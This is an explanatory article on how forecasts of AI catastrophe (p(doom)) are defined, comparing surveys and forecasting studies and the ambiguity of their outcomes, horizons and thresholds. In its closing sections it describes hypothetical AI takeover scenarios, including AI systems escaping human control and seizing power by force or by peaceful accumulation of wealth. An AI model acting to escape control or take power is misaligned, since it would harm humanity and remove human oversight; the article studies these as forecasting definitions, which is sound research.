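# Proposals to standardize definitions of AI catastrophe, and the objections to them

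## What an estimate of AI catastrophe has to specify

Researchers, company executives and professional forecasters publish estimates of the probability that artificial intelligence will cause a disaster on the scale of human extinction. Such an estimate is informally called p(doom), for "probability of doom". People who give one often don't specify what would count as doom, by when, or on what assumptions, so two people who both answer "10%" may mean different events. Some forecasters and researchers want shared definitions. Others reply that different decisions need different probabilities and that a single standard would discard information.

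An exchange in September 2026 showed this problem to a large audience. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend), replied that Coxon was right and wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed both posts. Hubinger gave a probability, which Coxon had not, and replaced Coxon's rough date with a period that would ordinarily be read as ending in September 2036.

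Some of the coverage then changed Hubinger's deadline to 2030. In the newsletter Not-Ship, Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) quoted the post correctly but a few lines later restated it as a greater than 10% chance that AI "will destroy us by 2030". The Irish Times used the same date in its headline, *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026). Hubinger's post contains no such date, and Shendruk cites no other source for it. The date probably comes from Coxon. Forlini's *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026) attributed it to Coxon alone. Holyrood's *Researchers warn AI ‘could kill us all’* (2026) had already combined the two posts, with "by the end of the decade" in the headline and Hubinger's "in the next decade" in the text below it.

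The two phrases sound alike, but their deadlines are about six years apart. If, for illustration, the danger were equal in every year and added up to 10% over ten years, the risk would be about 1.05% each year, and the probability of extinction by the end of 2030 would be about 4.4%. Under the same assumption of constant yearly risk, a 10% probability by the end of 2030 would imply nearly 22% over the full ten years. If the danger instead started small and grew, even less of Hubinger's 10% would fall by the end of 2030. That pattern would fit Hubinger's description of the risk from existing models as "low", which GDN Online reported.

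### The parts of an estimate

Besides the number, a complete estimate includes an outcome, a severity threshold, a time horizon, the assumed conditions, and a criterion for what counts as caused by AI.

Hubinger described an unusually definite outcome, the death of all humans. Samuel Marks, a colleague at Anthropic, wrote the same night of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", which is a broader category. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined that company's board the same week, described a third outcome. He expects humanity to permanently lose control of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) if companies build it without more robust alignment, and added that "most people could die" in that case, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*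 (2026) presented this as support for Hubinger. It supported him in spirit, but the death of most people is not extinction, and humanity could permanently lose control without any deaths. Humanity's loss of control over its future, whether or not many people die, is usually called disempowerment, and it is much harder to define than a death toll.

Extinction and permanent disempowerment usually both count as existential catastrophe, a broader term for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science* (Wright, 2026) cites Hubinger's new figure of ">10%" alongside an older one, in which he put the "chance of existential risk from AI" at around 80%. The difference doesn't necessarily mean that he changed his mind much, because the older figure covers a wider class of outcomes, Wright gives no deadline for it, and ">10%" is only a lower bound.

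A severity threshold is the minimum harm an event must cause to count. An estimate of catastrophe has to state one because the word "catastrophe", unlike "extinction", doesn't imply a particular amount of harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter (Grey and Segerie, 2025), calls a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly 10% of the world's population and humanity can still recover, and existential when humanity can never regain its full potential. "Affects" is broader than "kills", and the chapter's examples of catastrophic risk include mass unemployment and AI-enabled surveillance as well as pandemics. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), a project in which AI systems do the forecasting, uses several thresholds. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, puts the lowest at a thousand deaths or £1 billion in losses, and the highest at the death of a tenth of humanity.

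The time horizon is the date by which the event must occur for the forecast to count as correct. AIRO's forecasters put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050, so the upper bound for the same event is ten times higher at the later date. The horizon is the part people most easily leave out when they repeat a number, though a 10% chance over thirty years is a much milder claim than a 10% chance over ten. According to the commentator Doyle, Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern neural networks, gave a 10 to 20% chance of extinction within the next thirty years. Axios listed the same 10 to 20% next to Hubinger's figure without a horizon, as an echo of Hubinger's position.

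An estimate's conditions are what the forecaster assumes to be true. The probability of an event under such an assumption is called a conditional probability, and it can be far larger than the unconditional one. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 25% chance that superintelligence arrives before the deadline, a 40% chance of extinction if it does, and no chance of extinction by AI otherwise. The unconditional probability is 0.25 × 0.40, or 10%. The forecaster could give either 40% or 10% as their p(doom) in an interview.

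Hubinger's sentence states no condition. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) added one, reporting a 10% chance "without proper safeguards". This changes the claim, because if Hubinger's figure already allows for the possibility of safeguards arriving in time, the figure without them must be higher. An estimate can state its period and assumptions briefly, as a chart in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) does. The chart gives experts' estimates of catastrophic harm from several kinds of AI risk, including 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 12.8% for false information, and its description specifies the period 2025 to 2030 and assumes "the current business path".

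Finally, an estimate has to specify which causes count. Grey and Segerie sort AI risks into misuse, where people use AI to do harm; misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend; and systemic risks, which arise as AI spreads through economies and institutions without any one actor intending the result. An estimate that covers only misalignment will come out lower than one that also counts a terrorist's AI-designed virus. GDN Online noted that Hubinger did not spell out how AI would wipe people out. His figure could therefore cover misalignment alone or include misuse as well. Cases with mixed causes are harder to classify. If two states fight a nuclear war after an AI system gives one of them a false warning, reasonable people could disagree about whether that is an AI catastrophe, so somebody has to decide before the forecasting starts.

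### From a claim to a question

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist best known for measuring the accuracy of expert predictions, found that many experts were too vague to be held to account. As Harford summarizes it, Tetlock's remedy was to tie each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Forecasters use the term "operationalization" for a description of an event that is precise enough for observers to agree later whether it happened. Resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding whether it happened. Elicitation means collecting probability judgments from people or models in a structured way. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) does this through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), repeatedly surveying experts, the public and superforecasters, who are generalists selected for their accuracy on short-range questions.

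An operationalization of Hubinger's claim might read like this:

> Will fewer than 5,000 people be alive at the end of 8 September 2036 because of AI? AI counts as the cause if the deaths would not have happened without the actions of AI systems or people's use of them. This includes deaths from a pathogen that people designed with an AI's help and then released, but not deaths from a nuclear war that would have broken out without AI. Forecasters should weigh every course that the pace of AI progress and future laws and safeguards might take, rather than assume a particular one. Three judges, whom the organizers name in advance, will decide by majority on the published evidence. If they cannot establish the cause, the answer is no.

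Nearly every clause reflects a decision that Hubinger did not make. The threshold is 5,000 rather than zero so that the answer is still "yes" if a few people survive in a bunker. The causal test covers misuse, which he may not have meant to include. Another careful writer could draft a different question from the same post, and Hubinger might reasonably give it a different probability.

However carefully a definition is worded, judges can resolve a prediction that all humans will die only if it turns out to be false. Harford writes that setting a deadline and waiting is "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" for such a prediction. He sees an advantage in AIRO's lower thresholds for this reason, since people can observe smaller losses, and those might indicate something about the larger ones.

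### The case for dropping the term

Two years before Hubinger's post, Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, had argued that people worried about AI should give up the expression altogether. King lists some of the things it can mean:

- the probability that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years
- the probability that AI kills us within 80 to 200 years
- the probability that we die shortly after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks), given that it arrives
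- the same probability given superintelligence

King adds that there are about ten more readings. The podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses the term for the chance that AI kills us at any point in the indefinite future, and many people include nuclear war and climate change. The reasons for disagreement also differ by reading. Someone with a low number for the next ten years may simply doubt that language models can become AGI, while someone with a low number given superintelligence must think that aligning it is fairly easy. Two people can't tell what they disagree about unless each knows which question the other is answering.

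A commenter on the post gives an example of how this goes wrong. Alice says her p(doom) is 90%, meaning disempowerment. Bob says his is 5%, meaning extinction, and concludes that building AI is worth the risk. Alice assumes he thinks disempowerment is unlikely, but he thinks it is 95% likely and is willing to accept it. They seem to disagree about the facts, but they nearly agree on how likely disempowerment is and disagree about whether it is acceptable.

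King's other complaints are about persuasion. He argues that most people find explicit probabilities strange, that opponents dismiss them as invented, and that the term has become a sign of group membership. He calls the post "complete speculation" drawn from arguments on Twitter, and he offers little other evidence for these complaints. One commenter replied that if you say only that AI is risky, people will answer that every technology is risky and we are still alive, and then somebody has to bring the probabilities back. King's complaint about ambiguity is better supported, because the examples show it. To avoid the ambiguity, he advises naming the exact class of events when talking to people who understand probability and using ordinary language with everyone else.

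The term p(doom) stayed in use and remained ambiguous. Scribner, writing the day after Hubinger's post, described it as a best guess at the chance of "an existential catastrophe or doomsday scenario", and noted that some people mean extinction while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of control. A week later, Shendruk defined it as the probability of human extinction and listed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 10 to 25%. Scribner gives the same range as the chance of "a catastrophic outcome", and Axios quotes Amodei's 25% as the chance that things go "really, really badly", so Shendruk's list presents an estimate of a loosely defined bad outcome as an estimate of extinction.

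There is also no agreed method for estimating the probability, as Shendruk says directly. Wright reports that nobody has a real formula, including researchers at the leading laboratories, and Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". This problem is separate from the lack of a definition, because people could agree on exactly what they are estimating and still be guessing.

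### What "standardize" can mean

Proposals to standardize these estimates vary widely. The most demanding would require every published probability to refer to the same event, threshold, date and set of conditions. Under such a rule, Hubinger would have had to give his number for, say, the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050, whether or not that was what worried him. Readers could have compared his answer with anyone else's, but they would not have learned his view of extinction in the next ten years.

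A common core is a small set of questions that researchers ask in the same words in every study, alongside any others they choose. Hubinger could then have answered the shared questions and added his own. This suits organized surveys better than posts on X, because people posting there aren't given a set of questions to answer.

The least demanding version is a disclosure rule, which lets forecasters choose any event but requires them to state the outcome, threshold, horizon, conditions and causal test along with the number. King's advice to name the event is similar but less formal. Disclosure lets readers see that Hinton's thirty-year figure and Hubinger's ten-year figure are estimates of different things. To convert one into the other, readers also need an assumption about how the risk is spread over the years, such as the constant rate used above. An objection to one version may not apply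 to the others. For example, the objection that different decisions need different probabilities is strong against a single definition but very weak against a disclosure rule.

Even if estimates only have to disclose their time horizon, they need to state it as a specific date. Hubinger stated a time horizon, and readers still thought he meant 2030. "By September 2036" would have been harder to misread.

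## What shared definitions would make possible

Shared definitions could help researchers tell whether two people really disagree, pool estimates from different studies, track whether opinion is changing, and hold forecasters to account. The evidence is better for some of these benefits than for others, and some require a stricter standard.

### Telling real disagreement from verbal disagreement

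The exchange between Alice and Bob under *Stop talking about p(doom)* provides the simplest argument for shared definitions. Alice gave a p(doom) of 90% and Bob gave 5%. If they had instead given separate estimates for disempowerment and extinction, Alice would have said 90% for disempowerment and Bob 95%. The gap would have shrunk from 85 points to five, with Bob's estimate the higher one. Bob would have said 5% for extinction. Alice's estimate for extinction is unknown, since her 90% referred to disempowerment.

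The two questions would also change what Alice and Bob argue about next. Alice would see no need to convince Bob that AI systems are hard to control, and could instead argue about what people would lose if they were disempowered. The commenter invented both characters, so the example shows that this confusion can happen but not how often. The complaint doesn't come only from people who want to stop quoting probabilities. A commenter on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* thinks people working to prevent an AI takeover should have rough probabilities for it, but objects to p(doom) mainly because the term could mean a takeover, extinction, extinction through a takeover or the loss of all value.

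A related argument on LessWrong, the forum where King published the post, is that the ambiguity can make a bleak view sound mild. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined existential risk to include any outcome that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential. If AI systems took the roughly four billion galaxies within reach and left humans only the Solar System, many people would not call that doom, but it would fit Bostrom's definition. Someone could therefore put the probability of doom at 20% and of existential catastrophe at over 90% without contradiction. If they quoted only the 20%, they would seem to expect a good future for humanity, a view they neither hold nor have defended.

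Philosophers call this move a motte and bailey, after a castle with a strong tower (the motte) and a pleasant but exposed courtyard (the bailey). Here the motte is the claim that extinction is unlikely, and the bailey is the claim that existential catastrophe of any kind is unlikely. Ben Mann of Anthropic, for example, said in a podcast interview that his probability of existential risk was 0 to 10%. That is an unusually optimistic forecast if he meant Bostrom's category, but if he meant extinction, it leaves open how likely he thinks other existential catastrophes are.

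Every extinction is also an existential catastrophe, so the probability of extinction is only a minimum for the probability of existential catastrophe. Stating both numbers solves the problem, because the difference between them is the probability that humanity survives but loses most of its potential. Several people replied on the forum that hardly anyone outside philosophy uses Bostrom's definition or worries about distant galaxies. That is a good defense against the charge of evasion, but the listener still can't tell which event the speaker means.

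Shared definitions would leave much real disagreement in place. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), concludes that differing definitions explain only part of the dispute about when AGI will arrive. People with similar training who work in the same organizations and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts made up about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, even though all the experts answered the same questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, two groups who disagree about the facts put the probability of the same event, an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100,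 at 20% and 0.12%. A disclosure rule is enough to distinguish their case from Alice and Bob's, because people who define doom differently can still understand each other if they state their definitions.

### Pooling estimates

Averaging many people's estimates tends to cancel out their individual errors, but only if they are all estimating the same thing. The average of Alice's and Bob's numbers, 47.5%, is not the probability of any event. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, argued for pooled estimates in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He said that people in policy debates need a reference set of probabilities from experts and accurate forecasters. Even if both groups are wrong, others can then explain where and why they disagree with those probabilities.

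Two studies published within weeks of each other in 2026 could have supplied such a reference, but their results are very hard to combine. For the first, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries. The lead researchers work at the MIT FutureTech research group and the University of Queensland. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. The 24 risks ranged from toxic content to weapons. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about. For example, 34 people had the relevant expertise for environmental harm and 163 for lack of transparency.

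For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur by 2030. The scale defines every level in ten areas of harm, three of which appear here:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None to minor violations |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation |
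| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

If a risk could cause several types of harm, the experts had to use the highest level that applied, according to the instructions MIT FutureTech published with the data. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would therefore count as catastrophic.

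The experts rated each risk under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organizations and governments add no further AI-specific safeguards, and under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts. Under business as usual, the mean probability of a catastrophic outcome was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest for dangerous capabilities, at 21.5%, and for weapons and cyberattacks, at 21.0%. Under pragmatic mitigations, both figures fell to 12%. Five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed above 5%. The chart in Scribner's article, which shows 21.5% and 12.8%, matches this study's results.

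The University of Queensland's press release (2026) correctly listed a million deaths, $100 billion in losses and the global collapse of democracy as alternatives. A reader who remembers only the deaths will wrongly think that the experts gave each of 18 risks a 10% chance of killing a million people.

The second study is the ninth wave of LEAP, and its experts sound far less worried. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of AI causing one by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. The unconditional figure should lie between the two if every panelist thinks the risk is lowest under slow progress and highest under rapid progress. The highest MIT figure is between 20 and 270 times as large as that unconditional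 figure.

| | Saeri and colleagues | LEAP, ninth wave |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths required | More than 1 million | More than 10% of humanity, or about 800 million |
| Other harms that count | Nine areas, including money, rights and privacy | None |
| Cause | One of 24 risks at a time | AI as a whole |
| Assumption | No new AI-specific safeguards, or pragmatic ones | Slow or rapid AI progress |
| Answer | 100 points split among five levels | Probability of one event |
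| Summary figure | Mean | Median |
| Dates of survey | September to November 2025 | May to June 2026 |

The definitions alone could explain most of the gap. The best evidence is another question from the same LEAP survey, about an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, compared with 1% to 5% for the death of a tenth of humanity. Experts also gave a one-in-four chance that the smaller event would come by 2031. If they meant one in four given that it happens at all, as the Forecasting Research Institute's wording suggests, the probability by 2031 is about 0.62 × 0.25, or 16%, which is not far below the highest MIT figure. So the same people, in the same few weeks, gave at most 1% under one definition and about 16% under the other. The comparison with the MIT study is rough, because the LEAP threshold of 50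 deaths is much lower than the MIT threshold of a million, and the MIT scale counts harms, such as a global loss of privacy, that the LEAP question leaves out.

Saeri and colleagues expected this comparison and point out that earlier forecasting tournaments, with estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, used a threshold of about 800 million deaths. But the two studies also differ in other ways, and nobody can now separate the effects of those differences from the effect of the definitions.

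The choice of experts may have affected the MIT ratings. Some of the experts nominated themselves, and all of them rated risks in their own specialties. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such experts may be more worried than others, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

The choice between mean and median may matter just as much. If 80 of 100 experts answer 1% and the other 20 answer 50%, the median is 1% and the mean is nearly 11%. The MIT experts disagreed sharply about how many points to give catastrophic outcomes, so the median for some risks could be well below the published mean.

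The answer format may have pushed the MIT figures up too. Someone dividing 100 points among five boxes may leave a few in each, while someone asked about a single event can easily write 0.08%. This might help explain why even toxic content was given a probability of catastrophe above 5% with mitigations in place, though the breadth of the scale could too. Format can also change what a number refers to. A passage quoted under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) shows that FRI had to correct a result it had reported as a probability. The panelists had estimated what share of the panel would later say AI progress had been rapid, and their average answer was 23%.

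The MIT categories also overlap. If an AI system helped terrorists make a virus, the deaths could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and also under competitive dynamics if the developer had released the system early to beat a rival. Suppose 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup>) if the risks were independent, but only 10% if they were all names for the same disaster. The experts did not estimate this combined probability, and MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns readers not to combine the figures. The MIT study therefore has no number for AI as a whole to compare with LEAP's.

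Even within the MIT study, experts seem to have read the scale differently. One wrote that mitigations would struggle to keep the cost of AI discrimination under $20 billion a year. Five years of such losses would total $100 billion and count as catastrophic, but the scale has no level for a single year's loss, because it skips from $10 billion to $100 billion. Another expert asked whether to count all the harm that AI causes or only the harm beyond what would happen without AI. The money and death thresholds may not be equivalent. Saeri and colleagues suspect that authoritarian lock-in is closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million, and they suggest a separate Delphi study to agree on a severity scale.

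Both teams disclosed their definitions in detail. Readers can see why the numbers differ, but they can't convert one into the other, so disclosure alone isn't enough to pool the results. Even one shared question would have helped a lot. If both studies had asked for the probability that AI kills more than a million people by the end of 2030, and had published medians, the remaining gap would have come from the panels and methods. Researchers could then have estimated how much of the original gap came from the definitions.

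### Tracking change over time

A repeated question can show which way opinion is moving even when its wording is debatable. Sarma and colleagues describe a large survey that asked AI researchers when machines would outperform humans at every task. Between 2022 and 2023, the median answer moved from 2060 to 2047. The survey also asked when all human labor would be fully automated, and that median moved from 2164 to 2116. The two events sound alike, but the 2023 answers are 69 years apart, so the dates depend heavily on the definition. Both medians still moved earlier, and Sarma and colleagues consider that signal robust.

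Someone who compared the 2022 answer to the first question (2060) with the 2023 answer to the second (2116) would have concluded that researchers now expected advanced AI 56 years later. In fact, researchers expected it sooner on both questions. People make this kind of mistake with p(doom) whenever they compare a new estimate of extinction with an old estimate of existential risk.

Fewer forecasts of catastrophe can be compared. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament held from June to October 2022, which used the same threshold as LEAP, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Its experts put the chance that AI would cause this by 2030 at 0.35%. In 2026, LEAP's experts gave 0.08% or 1%, depending on the assumed pace of progress. Those figures can't be used to tell whether concern rose or fell, because the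 2022 question did not assume a pace of progress. That comparison would require an unconditional forecast from 2026.

Even that comparison would need care, because the deadline is closer. A forecaster who thought the yearly risk was constant would put the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 about half as high in mid-2026 as in mid-2022, since about half of the period has passed. An unchanged 0.35% would mean that the expected yearly risk had nearly doubled.

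A fixed threshold can also go out of date. Saeri and colleagues first set the catastrophic level for financial loss at $10 billion. They raised it to $100 billion after a trial with six experts, partly because some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage each year. A survey series that had adopted the first figure would have had to either keep a threshold that no longer marked anything unusual or change it and lose comparability with earlier results. Tracking probably justifies a few fixed questions, but the people who choose them need to expect that their thresholds may become outdated.

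### Holding forecasters to account

Tetlock argues for precise forecasts, in Harford's summary, because vague ones let experts avoid being wrong. LEAP offers a small example of how written rules prevent this. Its experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. A forecaster who had predicted early restrictions could have claimed to be right. But the Forecasting Research Institute did not count the order, because the question covered only initial release and Anthropic had already released the models.

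The MIT forecasts would be much harder to score. The business-as-usual figures assume that nobody adds safeguards specific to AI, so they no longer apply if a government adds one before 2030. The scale also has no rule for deciding when the world has suffered a "global loss of privacy". Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as summaries of what experts believe rather than as calibrated frequencies. That is reasonable for a study meant to rank risks, but it means the percentages can't be used to build a track record. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting too.

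For the largest catastrophes, good resolution criteria do little to help show which forecasters judged the risk better. Suppose one forecaster gives the death of a tenth of humanity by 2030 a probability of 1% and another gives it 0.08%. If it doesn't happen, they will have given that result probabilities of 99% and 99.92%. The ratio is only 1.009 to 1, which is almost no evidence in favor of the second forecaster. The outcome is more informative when the threshold is lower. LEAP's experts gave the event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage a 62% probability by 2050, and the general public gave it 35%, so either outcome will favor one group by about 1.7 to 1.

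This is a reason to ask short-run questions alongside long-run ones, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in its 2022 tournament, which included dozens of short-run questions. Short-run results are informative about catastrophe only if people who disagree about it also disagree about what will happen in the next few years. In the adversarial collaboration, the institute found that one of the best questions resolving by 2030 would close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

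## Choosing the outcome: countable deaths or lost control

FRI had to define an existential catastrophe before anyone in the adversarial collaboration could forecast one caused by AI. Its definition used only criteria that could be measured in numbers of people and dollars. FRI's researchers had also wanted to include humanity's loss of control over its future, which is a large part of what many people fear from AI, but they left it out and later explained why.

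### How FRI arrived at its definition

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe an eight-week debate among 22 people in April and May 2023. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 below 1% in FRI's 2022 tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field, and the organizers expected them to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

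FRI's team first wanted a definition close to that of the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. His definition covers extinction, a collapse of civilization from which humanity never recovers, and an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilization survives in a terrible form that nobody can escape. Josh Rosenberg, the report's first author, later said that even after several interviews with experts, the team struggled to find satisfying resolution criteria for dystopia or lost potential. Judges would have to agree on what humanity could otherwise have achieved and whether a bad regime would ever end.

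The team's advisers from the concerned side thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of what mattered, so the team dropped the rest. In the study, an existential catastrophe meant that at least one of these things happened:

- humanity goes extinct
- world GDP stays below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, for at least a million years, beginning before 2100
- the human population stays below one million for at least a million years, beginning before 2100

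World output in 2022 was about $100 trillion, so the second condition requires the economy to shrink by about 99%. The third requires the population to fall by more than 99.98%.

These numbers make the event precise, but nobody could use the last two conditions to score a forecast. A judge in 2101 could see that the population had fallen to 900,000, but not whether it would stay that low for a million years. Participants therefore still had to guess whether a collapse would be permanent, much as they would have had to with a dystopia.

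FRI did ask both groups the same question, which made their final medians comparable, at 20% for the concerned participants and 0.12% for the skeptics. The two groups' final estimates didn't overlap, since the highest among the skeptics was 2% and the lowest among the concerned participants was 2.4%.

### Takeovers that don't count

When FRI published the results, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that the definition covers only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expects from an AI takeover. He sees no clear reason why a takeover would make the economy collapse or the population fall below a million. By default, he expects advanced AI to make the economy grow enormously, and he expects whoever is in power to keep some humans around.

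In one of his scenarios, AI systems escape human control and take over by force, killing billions of people, or at least hundreds of millions, though many others survive. The AIs keep nearly all resources and leave humans perhaps a billionth, out of slight kindness or as part of a trade. In a civilization that has spread into space, even that share could support a huge population, much of it digital. GDP stays high and the population never falls below a million, so under FRI's criteria this is not an existential catastrophe.

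In another scenario, nobody dies. AI systems negotiate for legal rights, compete peacefully, respect most ordinary property and eventually earn most of the world's wealth and power. FRI's economic criterion doesn't capture this shift, because GDP measures how much an economy produces and not who owns the wealth.

The oddest case is a takeover in which AIs kill nearly everyone, leaving fewer than a million people alive, but freeze some of the others, keep the means to restore the species, and later give humanity a moderate amount of resources. If the population recovers within a million years, the answer under FRI's criteria is still no.

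Greenblatt suggested a different test for a takeover, whether the AIs in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. The table applies three criteria to the three scenarios.

| Scenario | FRI's existential catastrophe | More than 60% of people die within five years | AIs could easily kill humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent takeover with many survivors | No | Depends on the death toll | Yes |
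| Peaceful competition | No | No | Yes |
| Near-extermination, then recovery | No | Yes, if it is quick | Yes |

Greenblatt concedes that people might not see the peaceful scenario as very bad, since everyone now alive could live a full life with reasonable resources. He still counts it as an existential catastrophe because humanity would lose most of what it could have done in the long run.

His figure of a quarter is one person's estimate, and at least half of the concerned participants could hardly have shared it when the project began. Their median forecast was 25%, and if FRI's criteria captured only a quarter of the total risk, someone who gave that forecast would have to think an existential catastrophe was certain. The most worried participant ended the project at 55%, which would imply an impossible total risk of 220%.

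These participants pictured a different kind of takeover. One of them, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Riley, argued that an AI system misaligned enough to kill 60% of the population would very likely not mind killing the rest. It would want their energy and materials, it might see survivors as a threat or a nuisance, and its huge construction projects could kill them as a side effect. Greenblatt thinks that AIs might hold back from mass killing while they still needed human allies, and that killing would serve no purpose once they no longer needed them. FRI's definition works well for anyone who agrees with Riley but not for anyone who agrees with Greenblatt, so the choice of definition partly depends on a question the participants were supposed to be debating.

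Rosenberg pointed out that, as a check, FRI had also asked for the probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median was 32%, compared with 20% for existential catastrophe. This suggests that the group expected most such events to end in extinction or permanent collapse, and it supports Rosenberg's view that the definition captured a lot of the risk as the group saw it. But both questions count deaths, so the check can't show how much probability the group gave to takeovers in which few people die.

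At least one participant had such takeovers in mind. Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their forecasts during the project, and one of them did so after moving some probability from existential catastrophe to "takeover". Someone who saw only the lower forecast would think this participant had become less worried.

Rosenberg welcomed the objection. He agreed that a better question would have to define AI control of resources and power, and he thought Greenblatt's test went in a helpful direction. The test's advantages are that it covers all three scenarios and doesn't depend on what the AIs want or on what happens over the next million years.

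Without a further condition, Greenblatt's definition would also cover an AI government that people had deliberately chosen and that treated them well, since such a government could presumably kill them too. He therefore required that either nobody intended the AIs to be humanity's successors, or the people who appointed them would later think it would have been much better to keep control or appoint better-aligned AIs. He called it unfortunate that the definition had to be so complex. Under this condition, judges must again decide what people would have thought in other circumstances, which is close to the problem that led FRI to abandon Ord's wording.

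Observers might also struggle to tell whether the test had been met, because an AI system that could easily kill everyone would not need to demonstrate that it could. Disempowerment is easier to resolve than extinction in one respect, because people would still be alive to judge whether it had happened. But they might not know they had lost control, or might not be free to say so.

### How the definition changed the result

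FRI also asked its participants about a broader set of bad outcomes. These included extinction caused by AI, deliberately or by accident, or by people misusing AI; a 50% fall in the human population; and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 on a 10-point scale. The two groups nearly agreed on the probability of such outcomes over the next 1,000 years, with medians of 40% and 30%.

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) opened with this result, telling readers that even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe in the next 1,000 years. A reader who saw only the 20% and 0.12% would get a very different impression of the same 22 people. The two pairs of numbers differ in both outcome and time horizon. The survey also included a question about the broader set of outcomes by 2100, so the effects of these two differences can be separated.

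| Event | Concerned median | Skeptic median | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 19.9 |
| More than 60% of people die within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 | 31 |
| Any of the broader set by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 | 27.4 |
| Any of the broader set within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 |

Changing only the outcome reduced the ratio of the concerned group's median forecast to the skeptics' from 167 to less than 5. The ratio fell because the skeptics' median rose about 63-fold, while the concerned group's median less than doubled. The skeptics had argued that killing literally everyone is very hard, so a definition that required almost everyone to die made them look much less worried than one that didn't. But the gap in percentage points grew, so the broader definition brought the groups closer together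 only when their forecasts are compared as a ratio.

Extending the horizon then reduced both measures. The concerned group put nearly all of its probability before 2100 and added only 3% for the following century and 1% for the rest of the millennium. The skeptics gave 12% and 20% for those later periods. (The skeptics' three medians add up to about 40%, not 30%, because the medians of separate answers don't have to add up to the median of the total.)

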